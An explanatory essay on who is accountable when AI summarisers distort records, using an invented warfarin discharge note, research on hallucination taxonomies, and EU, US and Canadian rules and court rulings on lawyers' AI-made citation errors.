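# Who is accountable when an AI model restates a record and changes it

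## What changes when a model restates a record

Hospitals, courts, government agencies and businesses keep records that other people act on, such as patient charts, judgments, case files and official guidance. Someone who needed to know what was in a record used to open it or ask a colleague who had. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a growing share of this reading and summarizing. Stanford Medicine, for example, built ChatEHR, which answers clinicians' questions about a patient's chart. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, counted 23,000 sessions in ChatEHR's first three months, and users asked for summaries more than for anything else.

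A source record is the document or data that a reader would treat as authoritative. A restatement is any summary, paraphrase or answer in which a model puts a source record into new words. It can read well and link to the right source but still change a dose, a date, a legal holding or a degree of certainty. People may then act on the changed version, and they disagree about who should be accountable for the result.

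### How a summary tool works

A doctor who opens ChatEHR first chooses which kinds of data to load and from what period. Software pulls the matching entries from the chart and places them in the model's context window, the text the model can consider at one time. If the entries do not fit, the software splits them into chunks and processes them in parallel. The doctor then types a request, and the model writes a reply.

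Other tools can make the selection themselves. UCLA's trial *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* gives half of its 284 outpatient physicians a summariser from Epic, a supplier of health-record software. The summariser covers only some of a patient's notes; either the system picks recent ones or the physician picks them by hand, according to the copy of the trial registration on the website Syfrah.

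*RAG-TESTER* (2026) describes the steps of retrieval-augmented generation, the usual method for large collections of documents. Software cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the passages that best match the user's question and puts them into the model's input with the question, and the model answers from both.

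Up to this point the wording of the record is intact. The writing stage is different. For each next word, or part of a word, the model computes a probability for every candidate in its vocabulary, given the source passages, the instruction and whatever it has already written. Software picks a candidate, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If x is the input and y₁ to yₙ are the words of the summary, then

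P(summary | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The source is part of the input x, so it influences every word the model generates. But no step in this procedure copies a sentence from the source or compares the finished sentence with it. Supplying the right passage therefore makes a faithful answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) attributes this limit to word-by-word generation. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) tells judges in England and Wales that a public chatbot's output is the most likely combination of words, and "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

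Retrieval, in the strict sense, is finding a record and showing it unchanged, so a user who opens the same judgment twice reads the same text. A traditional search engine comes close to this. It can mislead by ranking the wrong page first, but its snippets are the page's own words. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) contrast this with generative search, where a model turns the pages it has found into new text. When they repeated queries that could be answered yes, no or neither, up to 27% of responses changed within five minutes. Some of that instability may come from the systems consulting different web pages the second time, so the figure doesn't measure rewording alone.

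An extractive summary copies whole sentences from a document and joins them together. It can leave out something important, but the sentences it keeps are unchanged. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), on a tool at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London, points out that generative summaries may also add unsupported statements, misstate numbers or subtly shift clinical priorities.

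### An invented discharge note

The patient, the note and the summary below are all invented. Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. The hospital's note reads:

> Mrs K's chest X-ray shows possible pneumonia, and she is taking antibiotics at home. We stopped her warfarin because her blood was clotting too slowly. Do not restart it before the repeat blood test on 14 May. The anticoagulation clinic will then decide whether to restart warfarin.

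A model condenses it for her family doctor (GP):

> Mrs K is taking antibiotics at home for confirmed pneumonia. The hospital stopped her warfarin, and she should restart it before her repeat blood test on 24 May. Her GP will then decide whether she stays on it.

| Note | Summary | What a reader might do |
|---|---|---|
| Do not restart warfarin before the test | Restart warfarin before the test | Give the drug to a patient whose blood already clots too slowly, and risk a serious bleed |
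| Test on 14 May | Test on 24 May | Miss the appointment |
| The anticoagulation clinic decides | The GP decides | Settle the matter without the clinic that was meant to settle it |
| Possible pneumonia | Confirmed pneumonia | Cancel further imaging and stop looking for another cause |

The errors compound one another. With the test on the wrong date, Mrs K could take warfarin for ten extra days before anyone checks her blood. The summary also reads smoothly, and it omits the slow clotting, the one detail that might have made a GP question the reversed instruction.

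Changes of this kind occur in real products. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three AI scribes, tools that draft a clinical note from a consultation. On one telephone call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the scribe's note included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. The consultations were recorded or scripted, so no patient was harmed. In ordinary use, a clinician signs such a note, which then becomes the source record for everyone who later reads the chart.

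### Faithfulness and truth

A restatement is faithful if it agrees with its source record, and true if it agrees with the facts. Suppose Mrs K's test is on 15 May, but someone at the hospital typed 14 May in the record. A summary that gives 14 May is faithful but false, and changing the date to 15 May would make it true but no longer faithful.

In *When Congress Hallucinates* (2026), former congressional staffer Marci Harris describes a real case in which an AI restatement was faithful to its sources but false. In an AI-generated answer, Google stated that a US House subcommittee had held a hearing on public access to legislative data. The House had cancelled votes the day before, members had left town, and the hearing never took place. But the committee's website still listed it on the original date, and the broadcaster C-SPAN had an automated page headed "Library of Congress Adviser Testifies".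 House staff had uploaded a postponement notice the previous evening, but to a repository where few people or search engines would find it. Harris concludes that no improvement to the model would have helped. She is right about the pages the tool used, but a tool that had reached the notice could have given the correct answer.

Conversely, a model may correct a record without saying so, which can look helpful to the reader. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that this is a failure. They say a summariser should report a controversial claim as written, and a tool that extracts clinical notes should keep the symptoms a patient reported even where they conflict with medical knowledge. They do allow the model to add a separate, explicit disclaimer. The worst outcome on their scale is "silent inversion", in which the summary reverses the source's claim without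 any sign that it has done so. A GP who reads "14 May, but the clinic's calendar shows 15 May" can ring the clinic and get the note fixed. If the summary gives only "15 May", the GP has no reason to check, so the mistake stays in the chart for the next reader, and any error in the model's "correction" goes unnoticed.

Some researchers accept summaries that add correct information missing from the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found that a model had added the year 2016 to a summary of an article on the London mayoral election. The article did not give the year, but 2016 was correct, and they defended such additions when they are accurate and improve the summary. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, add that checking against the source alone is unfair to human writers, who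 often supply outside context on purpose. Both points are reasonable for news or popular science, but people consult a medical chart or a court judgment to learn what a particular clinician found or a particular court decided, and general knowledge cannot supply that.

### Distortion, fabrication and omission

A distortion is a change to something in the source record, such as a number, a negation, a time, a person or a degree of certainty. The four changes in the table are all distortions. A fabrication is content with no basis in the source record. If the summary had said that Mrs K has no allergies, that would be a fabrication even if it were true, because the note does not mention allergies. An omission leaves out something the reader needed, such as the slow clotting, which the summary does not mention.

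To count errors, researchers usually break a text into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately as true or false. An example is "The repeat blood test is on 24 May." The summary's second sentence contains both this claim and the claim that the hospital stopped the warfarin. The warfarin claim is faithful to the record, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would not show which claim is wrong.

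Checking each claim in a summary does not reveal what the summary left out. Every summary leaves things out, and someone has to judge which omissions mattered. An omission can also happen before the model starts writing, if the selection step misses the relevant note. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that models tested on health records rarely hallucinated but often omitted relevant facts, particularly when the answer was scattered across the chart.

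"Hallucination" is the common word for AI errors, but its meaning varies between papers. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations into two types. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent information in the source document. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article named him only as a likely candidate. Extrinsic hallucinations add something the document does not support, such as the first name "Nigel" for the politician Zac Goldsmith. These types correspond roughly to distortion and fabrication. Neither covers omission, because the annotators marked only words that were in the summary.

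Later schemes classify errors differently. FRANK, a taxonomy described in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), sorts errors by whether they concern an entity, a predicate, a circumstance or the links between sentences. The labelling guide in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) separates unsupported facts from contradicted ones and adds a label for wrong medical facts, so it covers truth as well as faithfulness. Shah and colleagues use "hallucination" only for statements with no support in the chart. They call a lab value of 5.0 where the chart has 3.5 an "inaccuracy", whereas Maynez and colleagues would have called it an intrinsic hallucination. Hallucination rates based on different schemes may therefore count different errors.

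Changes in certainty are easy to overlook, because the subject of the sentence stays the same. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give each text a certainty c between 0 and 1 and take the difference:

δ = c(restatement) − c(source).

A positive δ means that the restatement expresses more certainty than its source. In one example, a radiology report offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and a model's paraphrase gave it as the explanation. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) explains that the difference matters to clinicians because a "possible" diagnosis may call for more imaging, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment. Even if Mrs K does have pneumonia, the summary distorted the note by stating the diagnosis with more certainty than the note's author did.

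### The parties, and what it means to be accountable

Several parties were involved in Mrs K's summary or affected by it. The record keeper wrote and stored the note. The maker is the company that develops the model or sells the product built on it, and the institution is the hospital, court, agency or business that uses the tool. A signer approves, files or signs a text that a model drafted. The reader, here the GP, acts on it. Mrs K, the person the record describes, bears the harm and may never see the note or the summary.

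One party can fill several roles. Stanford built ChatEHR, so it is an institution and partly a maker. A judge who relies on a summary when writing a judgment is a reader and then a signer, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary holds judges personally responsible for whatever is issued in their name. A role can also be empty. Nobody signed Google's answer about the hearing, and a physician who glances at a chart summary before an appointment signs nothing.

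"Accountable" is also used for three separate duties. The first is to explain the change: which passages the tool selected, which version of which model wrote the text, and how 14 May became 24 May. The second is to correct it, which includes finding the copies and telling the people who relied on them. The third is to pay for the harm. These duties can fall on different parties. The hospital may hold the logs, the GP's practice may hold the copy that needs correcting, and a court might order the maker to pay. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Shimeng Cai, 2026) reports that courts in China, Germany and the United States are already deciding cases about who is responsible when AI errors cause harm.

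People who have thought about the problem divide into four camps:

- A summary tool only helps people find the record, a premise that some oversight rules share, so responsibility stays with the reader, who can check the source, and with whoever keeps it.
- The professional or official who signs a text answers for everything in it, whoever or whatever wrote the draft.
- The institution answers, because it chose the tool, decided where staff would use it and can monitor the results.
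- The maker answers, because it designed the system that altered the record and is best placed to change how that system behaves.

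## The view that a summary tool only helps people find the record

On this view, an AI summary is a finding aid, like an index or a catalogue entry. The record is still there, and anyone who means to act on it should open it. Mrs K's doctor should have read the hospital's note before restarting her warfarin. The doctor is accountable for not reading it, the hospital is accountable for what it contains, and the company that sold the summary tool is accountable for neither. Few people defend this position explicitly, but it underlies the disclaimers on summary tools and several legal exemptions.

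### The case for the view

Readers have long relied on imperfect guides to records. A headnote is a short summary that an editor prints above a published judgment. In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), the US Supreme Court considered a headnote that had misstated one of the Court's earlier judgments. The Court explained that a headnote gives only the editor's understanding of a case, for the convenience of lawyers. Lawyers could avoid such errors by reading the judgment itself. They kept using headnotes because finding cases without them would take far longer. The Court still publishes its own summaries, with a notice that they are not part of the opinion.

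Operators of AI tools give similar warnings. Open Council Network, a British website, uses language models to summarise local council meetings. Its *AI-generated content and accuracy* (2026) warns that summaries may omit detail, merge topics or include unsupported statements, and that they are not official minutes. It advises readers to "compare any claim that matters to you against the original transcript or minute". Each meeting page links to the agenda papers and recordings. The operator reviews every error report and corrects summaries where appropriate, but generally leaves the source material unchanged.

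Strict rules would also have a drawback. If every tool that condenses text had to meet the standards for a medical device, a small site like this one might close, and most of its readers would probably not sit through the recordings instead. Courts have a similar interest in cheap tools. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator whose organisation tracks court cases with AI-invented citations, wants judges to have them too. In *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026), he asks why only Bay Street, Toronto's financial district, should benefit from AI.

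This view is most convincing when the record is wrong. Google's false answer about the cancelled congressional hearing matched the committee's web page, and the people who maintained that page were best placed to correct it.

### Rules that share the premise

The neutral-retrieval assumption is a rule's premise that a tool for looking up or condensing records does not change their meaning. Legislators seldom state it, so readers have to infer it from the tasks a rule groups together and from what the rule leaves untested. Four rules from the European Union and the United States show how much their tests differ.

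| Rule | What it settles | What the answer depends on | Does a change of wording matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether a tool in a sensitive field escapes the "high-risk" duties | The tool's intended task and its influence on decisions | Only through its influence |
| US medical-device exclusions | Whether health software counts as a medical device | The software's intended function, and whether a clinician can review the basis of its advice | Not directly |
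| US federal policy on agencies' use of AI | Whether an agency must apply extra safeguards | Whether the output is a "principal basis" for an important decision | No |
| Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act | Whether an online service is immune from a lawsuit over content | Who created or developed the content | Yes, if the change helps make the content unlawful |

The EU AI Act places extra duties on AI systems used for listed purposes, including recruitment, public benefits and the work of courts. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or perform a task that is only preparatory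 to an assessment, and it must not profile people.

Recital 53, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, describes the possible impact of preparatory tasks as "very low". Its examples include indexing, searching, "text and speech processing" and the translation of initial documents. Unlike indexing, translation replaces all of a document's words, and text processing could easily include summarising. The recital groups these tasks together because they come before the decision, but some of them can change the evidence the decision is based on.

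The European Commission has since proposed a narrower reading of the exemption in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that this narrow reading covers all four conditions. A system that forms part of a larger one is not exempt if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. Another firm, Freshfields, adds that only genuinely separable components with strictly procedural or preparatory functions can stay outside the high-risk class. A tool that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it may still be exempt, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

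Lawyers describe the role of a human reviewer differently. Arthur Cox, an Irish firm, reads the draft to mean that human involvement has no effect on classification, while WSGR Data Advisor writes that such involvement can indicate that an exemption applies. Both may be right, because a reviewer cannot change what a system is for, but the reviewer's part in the work may show how little the system contributes.

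The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of July 2026, amended the Act but did not remove the exemption. It matters here mainly because it delays parts of the Act, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains.

Makers decide whether Article 6(3) exempts their own products, based on each product's intended task. Suppose a company sells a tool that summarizes benefit applications and declares it preparatory. One file records that a claimant replied on 3 March, but the summary gives 13 March, which is after the deadline, and an official refuses the claim. Under the Commission's narrow reading, a regulator could argue that the tool was always high-risk because it influenced decisions. But the test for the exemption does not involve comparing any summary with its file.

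**Health software in the United States.** In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. One exclusion covers electronic patient records that store, transfer, reformat or display the equivalent of a paper chart, but not functions meant to interpret or analyse the record for diagnosis or treatment. Another covers software that supports clinicians' decisions. This software may display or analyse medical information and recommend a treatment, but it may not analyse medical images. The clinician must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

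Neither exclusion mentions summaries, and a chart summariser fits both awkwardly because it does more than display a chart but may not recommend anything. In its guidance on decision-support software, revised in January 2026, the FDA advises makers to describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how its logic works and how they validated it. The agency also no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

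The legal provision for independent review gives the reader a chance to check. It helps a doctor see whether a recommendation follows from the patient's data, but it helps less when the tool has changed the data in restating it. If a tool advised Mrs K's GP to restart warfarin and gave as its basis "hospital note: restart before test on 24 May", the GP could review that basis, find that it supported the advice, and still harm her by following it. To find the error, the GP would have to open the note itself.

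The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, set the current policy on their use of AI in an April 2025 memorandum. An AI use is "high-impact" when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. For these uses, the agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal.

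The test measures reliance but doesn't specify how much is enough. If the benefits official had read only the summary, it would clearly have been a principal basis for the refusal. If the official had read the whole file but copied the date from the summary, they could reasonably call the file the basis. The claimant would lose the money either way, but in the second case the agency might never have had to test the summariser.

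**Section 230**, a US statute of 1996, protects websites, search engines and other online services from many lawsuits over content that other people supply. A court may not treat the service as the publisher or speaker of information from another "information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A service that is immune for a user's words can therefore still be liable for its own.

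The rule suits ordinary retrieval well. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google over a search preview of a volume of Texas court cases. The preview joined text about a child-indecency case to the name of his unrelated case. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune. The preview was badly misleading, but its words came from the volume, and Google had made only automated changes such as removing spaces and altering the font.

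Makers of summary tools can argue from the statute's wording that it protects them. The software providers it lists include those whose tools "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or translate it, and a summary is a digest in the ordinary sense. But the list only describes who may claim the immunity, which still covers only information that somebody else provided. During the 2023 Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content can go beyond picking or digesting and so fall outside the protection. His remark was not a ruling, and judges are now hearing lawsuits over AI search answers.

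Section 230 is the only one of the four rules that depends on who wrote the words. Appeals courts commonly consider whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A close paraphrase of someone else's false accusation might not count as a material contribution. If a model turned "cleared of fraud" into "convicted of fraud", its maker would have trouble attributing the accusation to anyone else.

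### What courts tell judges about summarising

In December 2023 the judiciary of England and Wales issued guidance that accepted AI help with summarising but did not recommend AI for legal research, as the law firm Torys notes in *Is AI judging me?*. This ranking makes sense if the main danger is an invented case, which a search for new authorities is more likely to produce, but less sense if the danger is a changed holding in a real case. The guidance tells judges to take care that a summary is accurate, "as with any summary", which treats a model's summary much like a clerk's.

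The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, issued its first AI guidelines in September 2024. In *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, Felsky and Eltis (2024) forbid judges to delegate a decision to anyone, whether a clerk or a computer program. They encourage judges to use support such as clerks' advice, proofreading, spell-checkers and dictation, and write that these activities "should not be misconstrued as judicial decision-making". Summarising is not among their examples, but in June 2026 Chief Justice Richard Wagner said that AI might summarise documents but should never analyse the facts and the law to reach a judgment (Bronskill, 2026).

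Eleven courts told the magazine Canadian Lawyer that the 2024 guidelines shape how their judges approach generative AI. But Felsky and Eltis advised judges to verify AI output only "if at all possible", and warned in a footnote that human verification may not be achievable as models evolve.

The Council's second edition, of October 2026, goes further in encouraging judges to use AI. According to Mach, a judge will not usually have to disclose the use of an AI tool, any more than the use of a law clerk, translation software or a spell-checker. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Courts as institutions should also be ready to explain how they evaluated and approved their tools, and that evaluation could test whether summaries are faithful to the record. The comparison with clerks and spell-checkers is imperfect. A judge can ask a clerk where a date came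 from and can see each word that a spell-checker changes, but a summary allows neither check unless someone builds it in.

Quebec's four levels of court drew a more exact line in their *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, released on 4 September 2026. The guidelines let a judge consider using AI for a "strictly descriptive" summary of testimony, a document or a sequence of facts. The tool may help report who said or wrote what, and in what order, provided that the judge can verify all of this at the source. The guidelines call this descriptive selection. Deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible is normative selection, which belongs to the judge alone.

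Under these guidelines, a judge must independently check all generated content against the notes, recording, transcript or original document. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) quotes the English version: "No error can be attributed to the tool used." To that extent, the Quebec courts reject the assumption that a summary tool neutrally retrieves the record. But they still accept part of that assumption when they suggest that a tool can condense testimony without interpreting it.

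To reduce two hours of testimony to a page, a tool must drop most of what the witness said. Choosing what to keep is in effect a judgment of relevance, even if nobody asked for one. Rewording can also involve interpretation. Suppose a witness testified, "I think it was him", and the summary reads "She identified the defendant." The summary has removed a doubt that might matter to the verdict, though it looks like plain description. An optional checklist attached to the guidelines has judges consider whether their instructions to the tool call for interpretation. A judge could honestly answer no and still receive an interpretation. The main text also rules out any use that has the effect of interpreting disputed facts, but a judge would discover that effect only by checking the summary.

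Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, also finds the distinction unworkable, but for the opposite reason. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), he objects that it wastes AI's strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies. He adds that little remains to summarise, because judges may not give a tool confidential material or their notes on a current case, and may submit the parties' documents only after verifying them. He is right that the permission is narrow, but spotting inconsistencies depends on an accurate account of what each witness said, so wider permission would require at least as much checking.

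Another Canadian body comes closer to separating retrieval from restatement. The Action Committee's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Court Users*, which advises courts on litigants' and lawyers' use of AI, rates tools that create new content as riskier than those that retrieve information, transcribe audio or fill in forms. It recommends closer human oversight the more new content a tool creates, and notes that links to source data can make checking quicker. The committee does not place summaries on this scale. A summary is supposed to restate existing facts in new sentences, so a rule has to specify whether new wording alone counts as new content.

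A week after the Council's update, Salyzyn (2026) discussed the new guidelines in *Summarize This?*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, and credited the Council with "thoughtful engagement". Another Slaw column, *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, warns against assuming that "assistive" uses are low-risk. A judge may ask a tool to summarise the facts and then put some of that text into the judgment, gradually becoming its editor rather than its author. The column focuses mainly on the risk that judgments will come to sound and reason alike. Copying text from a summary could also carry a distorted fact into a judgment, where later courts would read it as part of the source record.

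### New text, and a reader who can check it

The main objection to the finding-aid view is that a restatement is new text. An index entry such as "warfarin, page 3" doesn't state what Mrs K should take. It may send her GP to the wrong page, but a GP who finds the right page will read the hospital's own words. The AI summary, however, contains instructions that the GP can follow without opening anything else.

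Headnotes are a better comparison because they are also new text. They also show that a wrong summary can displace its source. The headnote to *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) stated that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, a question that the Court's opinion did not decide. Within a few years the Supreme Court was citing the case for that proposition. But everyone who looked up *Santa Clara* saw the same headnote, so any lawyer could find the discrepancy and tell the others. A model may write a new summary for each request, so only one person may see a given error.

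Defenders of the view can answer that this reader still has the record. That is a good answer for a resident following council meetings. The resident can easily open the recording, a mistake usually does little harm, and anyone who skips the check misinforms only themselves. The answer is weaker when the reader cannot reach the original. A GP, for example, might receive a hospital summary without access to the hospital's chart. Even the council site's transcripts are machine-generated, and its operator warns that they may not match what people said, so only the recording can settle a dispute over wording.

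Checking also takes time, and the wrong date looks as plausible as the right one. To be sure of a summary, a reader must compare every claim with the record and then look for omissions, which amounts to reading the record. The Quebec courts acknowledge that checking can cancel out the time saved. Open Council Network gives more practical advice, which is to check only the claims that matter to the reader. That would have caught Mrs K's false test date. It would not have revealed that her blood was clotting too slowly, because the summary made no claim about clotting.

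The reply also assumes that the person who bears the risk is the one who can check, which is often untrue for charts, case files and benefit applications. Mrs K saw neither the summary nor the note, so she could not compare them. A disclaimer addressed to her GP gives the GP a reason to open the note, and may strengthen Mrs K's complaint if the GP doesn't. It does not give her a reason to accept the risk, or settle whether the hospital or the maker should also answer to her.

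## The view that whoever signs the text answers for it

Suppose Mrs K's GP had copied the faulty summary into a referral letter and signed it. The specialist would have read the letter as the GP's own account. People who hold this view think the specialist would be right to, because whoever signs a draft makes it their own statement and answers for it, whether the words came from a colleague, a template or a model. In September 2025 a Texas lawyer blamed AI for a motion in which at least six cases did not support the points he had cited them for. Judge Maya Guerra Gamble told him, "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature," according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes* (2025).

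Judges defend the rule on practical grounds. The signer can open the source before anyone else relies on the text, and usually has the training to understand it. A court that holds the signer responsible doesn't have to work out which program produced a sentence, or why. The rule also gives the signer a reason to check. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina reasoned that a lawyer who hands research and writing to a model "assumes the risk" of false authority, and that excusing lawyers who fail to check would encourage careless use.

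### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In US federal courts, the duty comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer, or a litigant without one, must sign every pleading and motion. By presenting the document, that person certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or will likely have it. The test is objective, so a lawyer who honestly believed a false summary of a case still breaks the rule if a reasonable lawyer would have read the case. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document, but a judge acting on their own initiative need not wait. The lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility.

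The duty of candour is a rule of professional conduct. In the American Bar Association's model version, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must correct any material false statement they made earlier. Carelessness alone does not breach the ban on false statements. But once an opponent points out that a cited case went the other way, the lawyer knows about the error, and leaving it uncorrected becomes a breach.

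*Leiske v. Kidd* was decided in Delaware's Court of Chancery under a state rule much like the federal one. In that ruling, Will (2026) calls the duties of inquiry and candour "nondelegable". A lawyer cannot meet them by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

Some courts have considered special rules for AI and decided against them. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea after many commenters replied that lawyers already had to submit accurate information, according to Elrod (2026) in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the Nebraska Supreme Court took a similar position in December 2026, in a case where a lawyer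 could not explain two invented citations but denied using AI to write that part of the brief. The duty to verify applied whether or not the lawyer had used AI.

Rule 11 is harder to apply to a misdescribed case than to an invented one. In *Fivehouse*, a government lawyer's brief attributed to real cases holdings they did not contain, but his legal positions were valid anyway. The North Carolina court therefore relied on its inherent authority, a court's power to punish abuse of its own process. Newer rules address accuracy directly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state has amended its court rules so that filings must verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* reports that Ontario's civil rules committee plans to consult lawyers on certifying quotations. An Ontario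 judge had recently referred a lawyer to the profession's regulator over a brief that cited real cases but quoted words that were not in them.

### What a clinician's signature certifies

Clinicians sign notes under looser rules. In US hospitals that treat Medicare patients, the person responsible for a service must authenticate each chart entry about it. Britain's General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, requires them to keep accurate records. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note therefore adopts it, and a patient who is harmed can sue for negligence. But neither rule specifies how much a doctor must check before signing, and auditors in Ontario found that doctors who use AI scribes don't have to attest that they reviewed the notes.

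How well a doctor can check depends on the kind of text. An AI scribe drafts a note of a consultation the doctor attended. A clinician who had just told a patient by telephone that an examination was impossible, as in Fox and colleagues' audit, should recognise invented findings at once. Smaller changes are harder to catch, because by the end of a clinic the doctor may not remember whether a patient mentioned two weeks of pain or three. If the hospital has deleted the recording, there is nothing to check the note against. When an AI summarises an old chart, the original notes are still there, but the doctor may never have read most of them.

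Courts also have a safeguard that clinics lack, because an opposing lawyer has an incentive to read a brief closely and report its errors. The errors in *Fivehouse* and *Leiske* came to light this way. Legal filings therefore offer the best-documented examples of what happens when a signer fails to check. Similar errors in charts are less likely to be found.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, has collected rulings on AI errors in court since April 2025. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material a model made up, plus some in which the court did not confirm the use of AI. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves. More than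 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Each entry sorts errors by type. "Fabricated" covers authorities that do not exist, "false quotes" covers words attributed to a real source that do not appear in it, and "misrepresented" covers real sources that do not support what the party claimed. Pfefferkorn describes another category for cases that later decisions have superseded.

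One filing can contain several types of error. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. For *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado case from July 2025, Charlotin lists more misrepresentations (five) than fabricated cases (four), along with two false quotations and a $6,000 penalty. Other entries contain no invented cases. In November 2025, a New York court publicly censured a lawyer over three misrepresented cases. The same month, according to Charlotin, a Vermont court required a lawyer to file its order over one false quotation in every pending Vermont Superior Court case in which they appeared.

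According to Social Science Space, fabricated citations were the most common type of error up to mid-December 2025, and misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. That ranking probably reflects how easy each type is to find. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, runs a free tool that looks up a citation and shows whether the case exists. It does not test whether the case supports the argument, and the only way Hicks lists to catch that is to read the case carefully. An opponent who only looks up the citations will report the invented cases but miss the misdescribed ones.

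The number of cases has started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, though recent counts may still grow as Charlotin finds more rulings. Robert largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and considers hallucinations less of a problem than the publicity suggests. That seems reasonable for invented cases, but the decline is weaker evidence about misdescribed cases, since fewer people look for them.

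The figures give little support to the argument that sanctions make signers check. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, counted the US entries that involve lawyers and found 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. Lawyers kept making the mistake after three years of well-publicised fines, and Law Times reports that Justice Fred Myers of the Ontario Superior Court considers US sanctions an ineffective deterrent. But far more lawyers were using AI by then, and nobody knows how many false sentences lawyers caught before filing because they feared sanctions.

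### Three briefs that gave real cases the wrong holding

The three rulings below concern briefs that a lawyer drafted or revised with AI and then filed without checking the sources. Each brief contained several errors, and the table shows one from each.

| Ruling | What the brief claimed about a real case | What the case was about | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, February 2026 | *Lewis v. Brown & Root* reversed sanctions against a lawyer for lack of evidence | It upheld the sanctions | $2,500 |
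| *Fivehouse v. Department of Defense*, May 2026 | *Dow AgroSciences* upheld a refusal to consider evidence from outside an agency's file | Whether a court could review a federal fisheries agency's opinion | Public reprimand |
| *Leiske v. Kidd*, November 2026 | *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* recognised that people who run a company usually share its financial interests | The use of company money for personal benefit | $2,500 |

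Only the first of these is strictly a distortion, because *Lewis* did rule on sanctions and the brief reported the opposite result. The other two are fabrications attributed to real cases. The "misrepresented" category in Charlotin's database covers both kinds of error.

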